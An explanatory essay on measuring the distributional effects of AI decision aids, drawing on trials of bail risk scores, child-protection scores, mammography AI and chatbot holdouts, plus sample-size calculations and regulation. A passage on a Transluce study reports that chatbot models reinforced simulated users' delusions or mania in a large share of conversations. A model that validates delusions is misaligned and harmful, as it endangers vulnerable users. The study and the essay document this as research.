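A recommendation usually affects a person only if it changes the decision about them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that randomly gave caseworkers a tool for matching unemployed people to job programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions, so even perfect suggestions would have achieved little. An evaluator therefore needs to measure decisions as well as later outcomes.

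Decision-makers also differ in how they respond to AI, and their responses change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in lung scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, when some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. The study is descriptive, so it doesn't show whether radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had started to trust it too much. A six-month trial would have missed the change.

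Many of these decisions are also made under a fixed capacity. An agency that can investigate only 30 of every 100 reported families has to drop one family for each one it adds, and an employer with one vacancy can hire only one applicant. Better predictions can still reduce total harm, but some people may lose a place they would otherwise have had. Fixed capacity can also cause spillovers in a trial if officials spend more time on cases that come with a score, leaving less for the others.

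### Outcomes seen for only some people

Nobody observes whether a person refused a loan would have repaid it or how a rejected job applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines whose outcomes appear in the data.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them default. A new model would also approve 600, including 500 of the same people, of whom 15 defaulted. The lender refused the other 100, so it doesn't know how many of them would have defaulted. If none did, the new default rate would be 2.5%. If 40 did, it would be 9.2%. The lender could assume they would behave like approved applicants with similar records, but a loan officer may have refused them for reasons the records don't show.

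The missing people often matter most to a distributional evaluation, because the decisions about them are the ones that would change. A lender could learn about them by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some would end up with debts they couldn't repay. For some decisions, it is better to use an outcome that another organisation records for everybody, such as hospital admissions.

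### Simulated winners and losers in mortgage lending

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used simulation to study how machine learning might affect American mortgage borrowers. They trained a traditional statistical model and a machine-learning model to predict default, then compared each borrower's predicted risk under the two. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to have a lower predicted risk under the machine-learning model. When the researchers put the predictions into a simple model of the credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between racial groups and within them. They attributed this mainly to the machine-learning model's greater flexibility, rather than to its ability to infer race from other information.

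The simulation scores each borrower with both models, so it can count winners and losers directly, which a randomised trial can't do. But no lender in the study changed its model or charged a borrower a different rate. The results depend on assumptions about how lenders would use the predictions, and the data on defaults cover only people who received a mortgage.

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) considers how regulators could use calculations like these. It points out that a trained model, unlike a loan officer's judgement, is fully specified before anyone uses it, so a regulator can test it before it harms anyone. The paper adds that a regulator who looks only at results after deployment may punish a lender for bad luck, such as a weak economy. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show whether the simulated losses occurred in practice.

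### Randomising what the decision-maker sees

In the most practical experiment, an AI produces a recommendation for every case, and the decision-maker is randomly assigned to see it or not. A human still makes every decision, so the trial compares humans deciding alone with humans using AI. Because the recommendation exists for every case, the trial also provides some evidence about the AI alone.

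Randomising case by case gives more precise estimates, but staff may apply what they learn from the scores to cases without one. Randomising whole offices makes this less likely, although an agency may have only a handful of them.

If the evaluator randomly assigns a family to a group each time neighbours or teachers report it, a family with repeated reports will probably end up in the AI group at some point. Keeping each person or family in the group they were first assigned to avoids this.

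The people affected also shouldn't know whether the decision-maker saw a recommendation. If a judge tells a defendant that a computer rated them high-risk, that alone may change how the defendant behaves, and the experiment will no longer measure only the effect of the judge's decision.

### A risk score for judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues believe it is the first such trial in a real-world setting. At an arrested person's first hearing there, the judge can require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to go free, or accept a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court.

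The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, rates the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or a new violent crime. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the score for every case and gave it to the judge if the case number ended in an even digit. The analysis covers 1,891 people and includes only each person's first case from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial.

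The table shows their counts for new crimes as percentages of all cases in each group.

| Decision and result | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |

A judge can err here by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The first row measures the first kind of error. Nobody can count the second kind, because we don't know how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

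Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that an evaluator can still measure the change in the second error. Because the assignment was effectively random, the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 0.7 points more of them, and so must have required unnecessary cash bail from 0.7 points fewer. In general,

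change in total errors = change in (bond, crime) − change in (bond, no crime).

Here the difference is −1.1 − 0.7, or about −1.7 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the score may have made no difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for recorded characteristics and also found no significant change in new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates.

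The score had some influence on the judge. Decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time without the score and 75.5% of the time with it.

### Estimating what the AI would do alone

The trial had no group in which the formula made the decisions. But when the formula and the judge agree, they make the same errors, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree.

In the group without the score, the judge gave signature bonds in 195 cases where the formula recommended cash bail. The records show which of these people went on to commit a crime, and so how often the formula would have been right. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond. The evaluator can't know how these people would have behaved on a signature bond, so the calculation allows for anything from none to all of them committing a crime. This gives a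 range, as with the fraction made worse off. The group with the score had only 70 such cases, and because the two groups are alike, its outcomes help narrow the range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the formula alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Whether that makes the formula worse overall depends on how much an unnecessary bail decision counts relative to a wrongly granted signature bond. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if the bail error counted at least 1.63 times as much as the bond error. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if the bail error counted only 0.35 times as much. The formula was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

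Researchers can use the same data to test any AI that can process the old cases, including one built after the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was also harsher than the judge. It received only the information used to calculate the risk score, while the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. A current model with the full case file might do better.

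The method measures only how well decisions match the way people would behave if released on a signature bond. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime after such a release, even if they would commit the same crime after paying bail. Distinguishing the people whom bail would stop from offending from those it wouldn't requires stronger assumptions.

### Which defendants the score affected

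The counts that Imai and colleagues published also show how often the judge required cash bail from each group.

| Group | People | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 21.0% | 8.2% | −12.8 points |
| White women | 246 | 20.9% | 20.6% | −0.3 points |
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% | +1.2 points |
| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% | +2.4 points |

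The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12, although the formula doesn't use sex. An audit of the formula alone could not have measured this change, because it arose in the judge's decisions. The evidence is weak, though. The increase has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the large drop among non-white women comes from 17 cash bail decisions without the score and 6 with it. Chance would produce a change that striking in at least one of the four groups about 8% of the time.

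Imai and colleagues describe the difference between men and women as only suggestive, and they found little effect on racial differences. In a more detailed analysis, the score appeared to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky.

The experiment also evaluated only one judge, so others might use the score differently. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studied bail decisions without an experiment and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. That seems to conflict with the Dane County result, but the algorithms, courts and methods all differed. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

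### A child-protection trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a decision with a similar structure. A Colorado county receives reports of possible child abuse or neglect and investigates about 30% of them. Teams of about five social workers choose which families to visit. From November 2020 to March 2022, the county randomly assigned whether a risk score was available to the teams for each household, and kept the same assignment if someone reported the family again. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children.

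Statewide hospital records largely avoided the selective labels problem, because they cover children whether or not a social worker visited. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and drug exposure, into an index of harm. Teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, but the results measure the effect of having access to the score, whether or not teams used it.

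| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury-related hospital visits per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | 0.004 |

The last row is a threshold effect, with the threshold set at the worst 1% of children in the two groups combined. It means about 20 fewer children had extreme levels of harm, and it suggests that the benefit was largest where harm was most severe. But Grimon and Mills didn't preregister this threshold or the index that combines the six kinds of hospital visit. They did preregister the six kinds themselves, but none fell significantly at the 5% level. The injury estimate has also shrunk from the 29% fall they reported in the January 2025 version. The trial is fairly good evidence that access reduced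 harm, but weaker evidence about how much.

Access to the scores didn't change the number of investigations, and workers didn't visit more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better in other ways. Among children they decided not to visit, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen a score. None of these children was investigated at that point, so the difference probably reflects which children the teams chose not to visit. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, teams paid more attention to recent changes.

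The number of investigative visits didn't change, so some children must have gained a visit and others lost one. Average harm fell, so the gains outweighed the losses, but some children may have lost a visit that would have protected them, and the trial can't identify which ones. The trial found no sign that children without a score did worse on days when more of the other cases had scores, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out.

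### Effects on disadvantaged children

Without the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families suffered more harm than other children. Black children also appeared to, but that estimate was imprecise. Access to the score reduced the estimated gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software error.

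The trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without access investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. Teams with access investigated both at similar rates. But some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

State law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, so the county couldn't let the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the visited children it would have passed over would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, workers with access to the algorithm did about as well as the algorithm alone, or slightly better. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have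 led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than when workers decided without it.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which randomised supervisors' access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County and found a different pattern of decisions. Access led to more services and foster-care placements for the children with the highest scores, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps widened. However, later reports are a less reliable outcome than hospital visits. In Colorado, access had no clear effect on repeat reports even though hospital-recorded harm fell, and a child in foster care may attract fewer reports because they no longer live at home.

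### What 106,000 women can and can't show

Larger trials help, but even a very large sample contains few cases of a rare outcome. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI rated each scan's risk, and most scans then went to one radiologist instead of two.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Earlier results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

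Selective labels affect screening too. Doctors don't take tissue samples from women whose scans look clear, so they may find a missed cancer only when it causes symptoms. The trial therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is because fewer than two women in every 1,000 receive such a diagnosis. At 1.7 per 1,000, each half of the trial would have roughly 90 cases, so a 12% reduction means about 11 fewer. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(90 + 90), or 13, between the halves. In a subgroup with a tenth of the women, each half would have about nine cases, and the trial could reliably detect a benefit only if AI support eliminated nearly all the cases in its half.

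False alarms are several times more common than these cancers, so the trial can compare them in smaller groups. It can also compare detection rates between broad groups, such as older and younger women. But it can't show whether AI support saves lives, because some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. It also can't show how many women had a cancer that was missed with AI support but that two radiologists would have found.

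### The case for evaluating predictions as interventions

Developers usually test a prediction system by checking its accuracy on past data. Liu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for a deployed system, because deployment changes how an organisation treats people. They propose evaluating it like any other policy change, by its effects on decisions and outcomes.

A system's predictive accuracy alone doesn't show whether using it improves people's outcomes. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out found little or no effect on their success. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that using data to guide student advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

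Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. New Jersey introduced a risk score for arrested people as part of a wider bail reform, and pretrial detention then fell by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such scores are hard to separate from those of other reforms. They also want evaluators to consider what the organisation would do without the system. A housing agency, for example, might use fixed priority categories, which also have biases, or might help more people by spending the money on extra housing.

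Experiments face legal, practical and ethical objections. The legal objection is strongest against letting an AI decide alone, as in Colorado. It is weaker against randomising a recommendation, because a human still decides every case under the usual rules.

Delay is a bigger problem. Dane County began its trial in 2017 and stopped assigning cases at the end of 2019, but in February 2026 Imai still described two-year follow-up for only half the sample. A developer may have replaced the system several times by then. Researchers can shorten the wait by using existing records, as Grimon and Mills did, and the method for testing an AI on old cases lets them evaluate some new models without a new trial.

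An agency may also think it wrong to withhold a tool that could protect a child, or to test a possibly biased tool on real cases. Good existing evidence that the tool works is a strong reason not to withhold it, and a serious fault found by simpler checks is a strong reason not to test it on people. Without either kind of evidence, giving the tool to everyone exposes more people to an unknown effect than a test would.

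Some organisations can't or won't randomise. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) relied partly on changes in trends over time, and acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial. An agency that doesn't randomise can still record, for every case, what the system recommended, what the official decided and what happened next. Without all three, a later evaluator may not be able to tell whether the system gave bad advice or officials ignored good advice.

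## What labs and regulators can collect, require and publish

A distributional evaluation usually needs records from several organisations. A lab that runs a chatbot can see every message and switch a feature off for randomly chosen accounts, but it rarely learns whether a user later lost a job or went to hospital. Employers know what their staff produce and earn, schools hold exam marks, and hospitals and tax offices hold health and income records, but these organisations usually don't know who used which AI system. Regulators can order companies to hand over data, and some can link it to public records.

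In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) want providers of general-purpose models to disclose whom they supply and to study how development decisions affect different groups. Deployers, which build those models into products or use them internally, would run evaluations in context and disclose information about users, because they are closer to the people affected. These disclosures can help an evaluator choose which deployments and users to study. Measuring an effect also requires a comparison group, which somebody has to set up before everyone has the system.

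### Random holdouts and staged releases

A holdout is a random group of users who go without a feature after everyone else gets it. Suppose a lab adds long-term memory to its chatbot. It randomly selects 1% of existing accounts, leaves memory off for them for a year, and follows both groups. Comparing them shows the effect of access to memory. Technology companies already run many short experiments on engagement, but a loss of skills or friendships could take much longer to appear.

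The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends keeping a holdout and tagging every version, because AI products keep changing. The tags let analysts check whether the effect changed after an update.

Users in the holdout can still use a rival chatbot that has memory, so the comparison measures what this feature adds to the other products available. No single lab can use a holdout to measure the effect of chatbots in general.

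A staged release in random order is easier to justify, since everyone gets the feature eventually. But the comparison ends when the last group gets access, so a six-month release can't measure a harm that takes a year to develop unless a small group waits longer. Releasing by region lets the evaluator use public statistics, such as hospital admissions, without accessing anyone's personal records, but 20 regions provide only 20 units to compare.

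If everybody already has the feature, the evaluator can randomise who is encouraged to use it. For example, a lab might invite a random half of its users to turn on reminders to take a break. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, published in December 2024 and updated in July 2025, lists this option alongside randomising access and timing. Randomising encouragement needs a large sample, because all the information comes from users who are persuaded by the invitation.

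In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues describe a partnership in which the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives pupils feedback on essays, and academic researchers ran a randomised evaluation. Pupils with Letrus wrote more essays and did better on national writing tests, and the state then expanded it to all its schools. An education authority that wanted to measure effects over several years would have to ask some randomly chosen schools to wait for access.

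Early measures can sometimes predict an outcome that takes a long time to appear. The Center for Global Development suggests combining several, such as regular use and changes in behaviour, into a "surrogate index". Early measures can also be misleading, as with the Turkish mathematics tutors, where the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. A surrogate therefore needs checking against the real outcome, preferably with a similar product.

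### Surveys, linked records and consent

A survey is the simplest way to learn what happened outside the product. Both groups should get the same questions on the same dates. Developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so questions about facts, such as hours worked, are more reliable than questions about the AI's effect. People who are doing badly may be less likely to reply. The evaluator can try harder to reach a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and check whether their answers differ from the rest.

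Linking accounts to official records avoids much of the non-response. One workable arrangement is:

1. The lab sends a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, each person's identity and assigned group, but no conversations.
2. A hospital system sends the same office identities and outcomes.
3. The office matches the two lists, replaces names with random codes and deletes the identities.
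4. Analysts work on the coded file inside a secure computer system, and staff check the results for anything that could identify a person before releasing them.

The share of people matched should be similar in both groups. A large difference would suggest that the link has made the groups less comparable.

For a yes/no outcome, the lab needs to get back only four numbers, the size of each group and how many people in each had the outcome. Estimating threshold effects at a series of values takes a few more counts, which analysts can also use to approximate the quantile effects. An evaluation can therefore measure much of the distribution without giving the lab anyone's medical or tax record.

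People should decide whether to allow their records to be linked before the lab assigns them to a group. If the lab asks afterwards, users who have enjoyed the feature may agree more often than users who never had it. EU data-protection law gives health records extra protection, so the evaluator usually needs explicit consent or a specific legal ground for research. Terms of service that allow product tests are not enough. A study that relies on consent measures the effect only on people who agree, and people in crisis may be the least likely to do so. A statistics office with legal power to link records without consent can include them, but using sensitive information this way calls for independent ethical review and strict limits on later use.

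Holdouts suit features whose benefits are uncertain. If there is good evidence that a safeguard protects people at risk, withholding it to get a better estimate is hard to defend. An independent committee should see the results as they accumulate and have the power to end the experiment early.

### Outside analysts

A lab has a stake in what its own data show, so it helps if outsiders can study the data too. A study published in August 2026 by Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how they can get access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used this information to make 157 simulated users more realistic, then generated over 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of AI models.

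The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of these conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce released the transcripts and a privacy-preserving dataset on real use. It also released a template of its legal agreements with the labs and disclosed the conditions it worked under, so readers can judge its independence as well as its results.

The study measured how models respond to deliberately difficult cases, so it can't show how many real users got better or worse. A similar agreement could give the outside team group assignments and linked outcomes from a holdout. It should settle in advance who can delay or edit the results.

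### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

Estimates in the tails are imprecise, and for rare harms the numbers become very large. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates of harm without and with the system. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

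| Rate without the system | Rate with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1.0 per 1,000 | 1.5 per 1,000 | about 78,000 |
| 0.1 per 1,000 | 0.15 per 1,000 | about 784,000 |
| 1.0 per 1,000 | 1.1 per 1,000 | about 1.6 million |

In the third row, the evaluator would expect about 78 cases without the system and 117 with it. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(78 + 117), or 14 cases, so the expected difference of about 39 is much larger than chance would usually produce. With 7,800 people per group, the expected counts would be 8 and 12, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

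If only a fifth of the people with access use the system, and it raises their rate from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000, the rate for everyone with access rises only to 1.1. The study then needs about 20 times as many people as it would if everyone with access used the system, as the last row shows. A harm confined to one age group also takes a larger study to find, because the 78,000 have to come from that age group.

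Labs have an advantage here because they can compare a small holdout with millions of people who have the feature. At that scale, almost all the uncertainty comes from the holdout, and about 31,000 people in it are enough to detect the rise from 1.0 to 1.5. That is 0.3% of users for a lab with 10 million. If only half of users agree to linkage, the holdout has to be twice as large. Few employers or schools could run such a study alone, though several could agree on one outcome and pool their counts.

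A small study that finds no cases of a harm is only weak evidence that the harm is rare. If none of n people experience it, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

### Prevalence figures without a comparison group

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that, of the users active in a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fell into more than one category. At the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, 0.15% would be 1.35 million people.

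The 0.15% figure is a good reason to build safeguards, but it doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. It could be the same whether ChatGPT helped or harmed people.

| Share in crisis if they had no access (unknown) | Share in crisis with access | Effect per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 500 more people in crisis |
| 0.15% | 0.15% | No net change |
| 0.20% | 0.15% | 500 fewer people in crisis |

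Comparing users with non-users wouldn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The comparison would also need an outcome recorded for both groups, since non-users write no messages for OpenAI to classify.

Detection errors can also distort the published rates of rare cases. OpenAI notes that finding a useful share of these cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 500 users in a million are in crisis, and the detection system catches 400 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,400 people, or 0.14%, and most of them would not be in crisis. A small change to the detection system could move the published figure more than a real change in users' health. If the error rates are the same in two randomly assigned groups, the false alarms largely cancel when the evaluator subtracts one group's flagged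 rate from the other's.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of the company's mental health standards by 65%. This is a change in the model's behaviour. To learn whether fewer users came to harm, OpenAI would have needed to release the update to users in random order and track what happened to them.

Hospitals record outcomes that labs miss, but their figures need a comparison too. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were patients in their first episode of psychosis. This would suggest that such patients are more vulnerable only if first episodes are less common among similar patients whose illness was unrelated to chatbots. Even then, the difference could arise because younger people use chatbots more and have more first episodes.

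Usage statistics have the same limit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows from aggregated data that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. An evaluator could use such data to plan a sample, but not to tell whether heavier use is good or bad for the people concerned.

### What official guidance and law ask for

The UK guidance comes closer than the other official documents here to recommending a distributional evaluation. It advises government evaluators to consider a randomised trial first, describe the comparison group, record the model used, and plan samples large enough to measure average effects in important groups. If a group is small, they can recruit more of its members and reweight the results. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it concentrates on averages for the whole population and for groups rather than on quantiles or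 the fraction made worse off.

*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* gives an invented example in which officers using an AI fraud detector reject 10% of 20,000 grant applications, while officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. The same share of rejections is overturned on appeal in both groups, so the guidance concludes that the AI didn't lead to more rejections of legitimate applications. But the AI group made 2,000 rejections and the other group 1,000, so the same share means twice as many overturned rejections. If the share is 4%, the AI group wrongly rejected 80 applicants and the other group 40. Neither figure includes wrongly rejected applicants who never appealed.

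The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain organisations first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and the plans for human oversight and complaints. They can do all this without measuring anyone's outcomes. The duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU's digital omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones it to December 2027.

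In the United States, no general federal law requires private companies to measure how their AI changes people's outcomes. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, write an impact assessment and monitor for adverse effects, but it doesn't require a comparison group. State laws on the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

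New York City has the clearest parity rule. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. An employer can comply without knowing whether the tool raised or lowered any group's chance of a job.

| Rule | Who follows it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UK guidance | Government evaluators, as advice | An effect, overall and by group |
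| EU fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some private companies | A description of expected risks |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | A description, with testing and monitoring |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large AI developers | A description of safety practices, with incident reports |
| New York City hiring law | Employers using automated hiring tools | A parity metric |

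Raman and colleagues argue that AI rules in general focus on acute risks from a model or system and pay less attention to gradual harms across society. An incident report can record one person's death, but a small drop in earnings spread over a million people shows up only in a comparison of distributions.

### How seldom regulators quantify net benefits by group

Agencies that are asked to consider distribution may not quantify it. Since 1993, American agencies have had instructions to consider the distributive effects of regulations. Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, examined 907 cost-benefit analyses of proposed policies of all kinds from 2016 to 2020.

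| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses in the sample | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Discussed effects on a demographic group | 17 (9%) | 28 (6%) | 15 (7%) |
| Calculated net benefits for a group | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two American cases were a rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands and the later withdrawal of that rule. The European case was about workers' exposure to carcinogens.

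The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the search methods differed. In the United States, Cecot and colleagues looked for distributional analysis only in the 45 studies they could find that put money values on some benefits and costs. Seventeen of those included a distributional analysis, so the 9% may be too low. They also left out most spending and tax policies, where such analysis may be more common. Even with these limits, three calculations of net benefits in 907 analyses is very few.

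An earlier American study, *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation* (Cecot and Hahn, 2022), helps to explain the gap. It found that 20% of 187 analyses calculated some benefits by group and 19% calculated some costs by group. The benefits were usually for demographic groups and the costs usually for industries, so only two analyses gave net benefits for a specific demographic group. The problem persisted even after the Biden administration made equity a priority. Cecot and colleagues checked eight distributional analyses from the administration's first two years and found that seven discussed environmental justice but none calculated net benefits for a group.

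Some British analyses used distributional weights, which count a pound as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. An assessment of energy-bill subsidies multiplied payments to the poorest tenth by 5.3 and payments to the richest tenth by 0.3, but Cecot and colleagues found no analysis in it of who would bear the cost. An evaluation of an AI system could have the same gap if it counted the time that claims handlers save but left out the customers who get worse answers.

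These are all forecasts made before the policy took effect. A regulator with access to holdout data could replace part of a forecast with a measured effect. It would still need to value the gains and losses, some of which will be too small or too hard to measure to justify the expense.

### A one-page reporting standard

A study that publishes the following would let an outsider check its main conclusions. For many deployments, the report could fit on one page, with the data and code available separately.

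| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| System | Model versions, instructions, settings and dates of updates |
| Comparison | What people without access used, including other AI |
| Assignment | How people, teams or regions got access; without randomisation, the assumption that replaces it |
| People | Numbers assigned, followed and lost in each group, and anyone affected whom the study didn't count |
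| Use | Share of each group that used the system |
| Outcomes | The main outcome and at least one likely harm, with the date of measurement |
| Average effect | Effect of access, with a 95% interval |
| Distribution | Effects at thresholds and quantiles chosen in advance, with a simultaneous band |
| Groups | Effect in each group, differences between groups and the number of groups tested |
| People made worse off | The range the data allow, and any assumption that narrows it |
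| Rare harms | Cases in each group, and the smallest rise the study could reliably detect |
| Plan | The preregistered plan and every departure from it |
| Independence | Who paid, who held the data and who could delay or change publication |

If an item is missing for a good reason, such as privacy, the report should give the reason.

### Questions for judging someone else's study

- What is the comparison? A figure for users alone is a prevalence, and a change over time may have other causes.
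- Would the outcome reveal the harm you are worried about, and did the study measure it late enough?
- Who is missing? Look for people who left, rejected applicants, customers and colleagues.
- If people chose the system or managers chose for them, how would the two groups have differed without it?
- Does a claim about "the weakest users" refer to people identified before the launch, or only to the bottom of the later distribution?
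- Did the same noisy score both sort people into groups and serve as their baseline?
- How many outcomes, quantiles and groups did the analysts try before finding the one in the headline?
- If the study found no significant harm, does the interval exclude a loss large enough to matter?
- Does a count of people harmed come with a range? If it is a single number, which assumption produced it?
- Could one person's gain have come at the expense of someone in the comparison group?
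- Are the model, the users and the alternatives still similar to those in the study?
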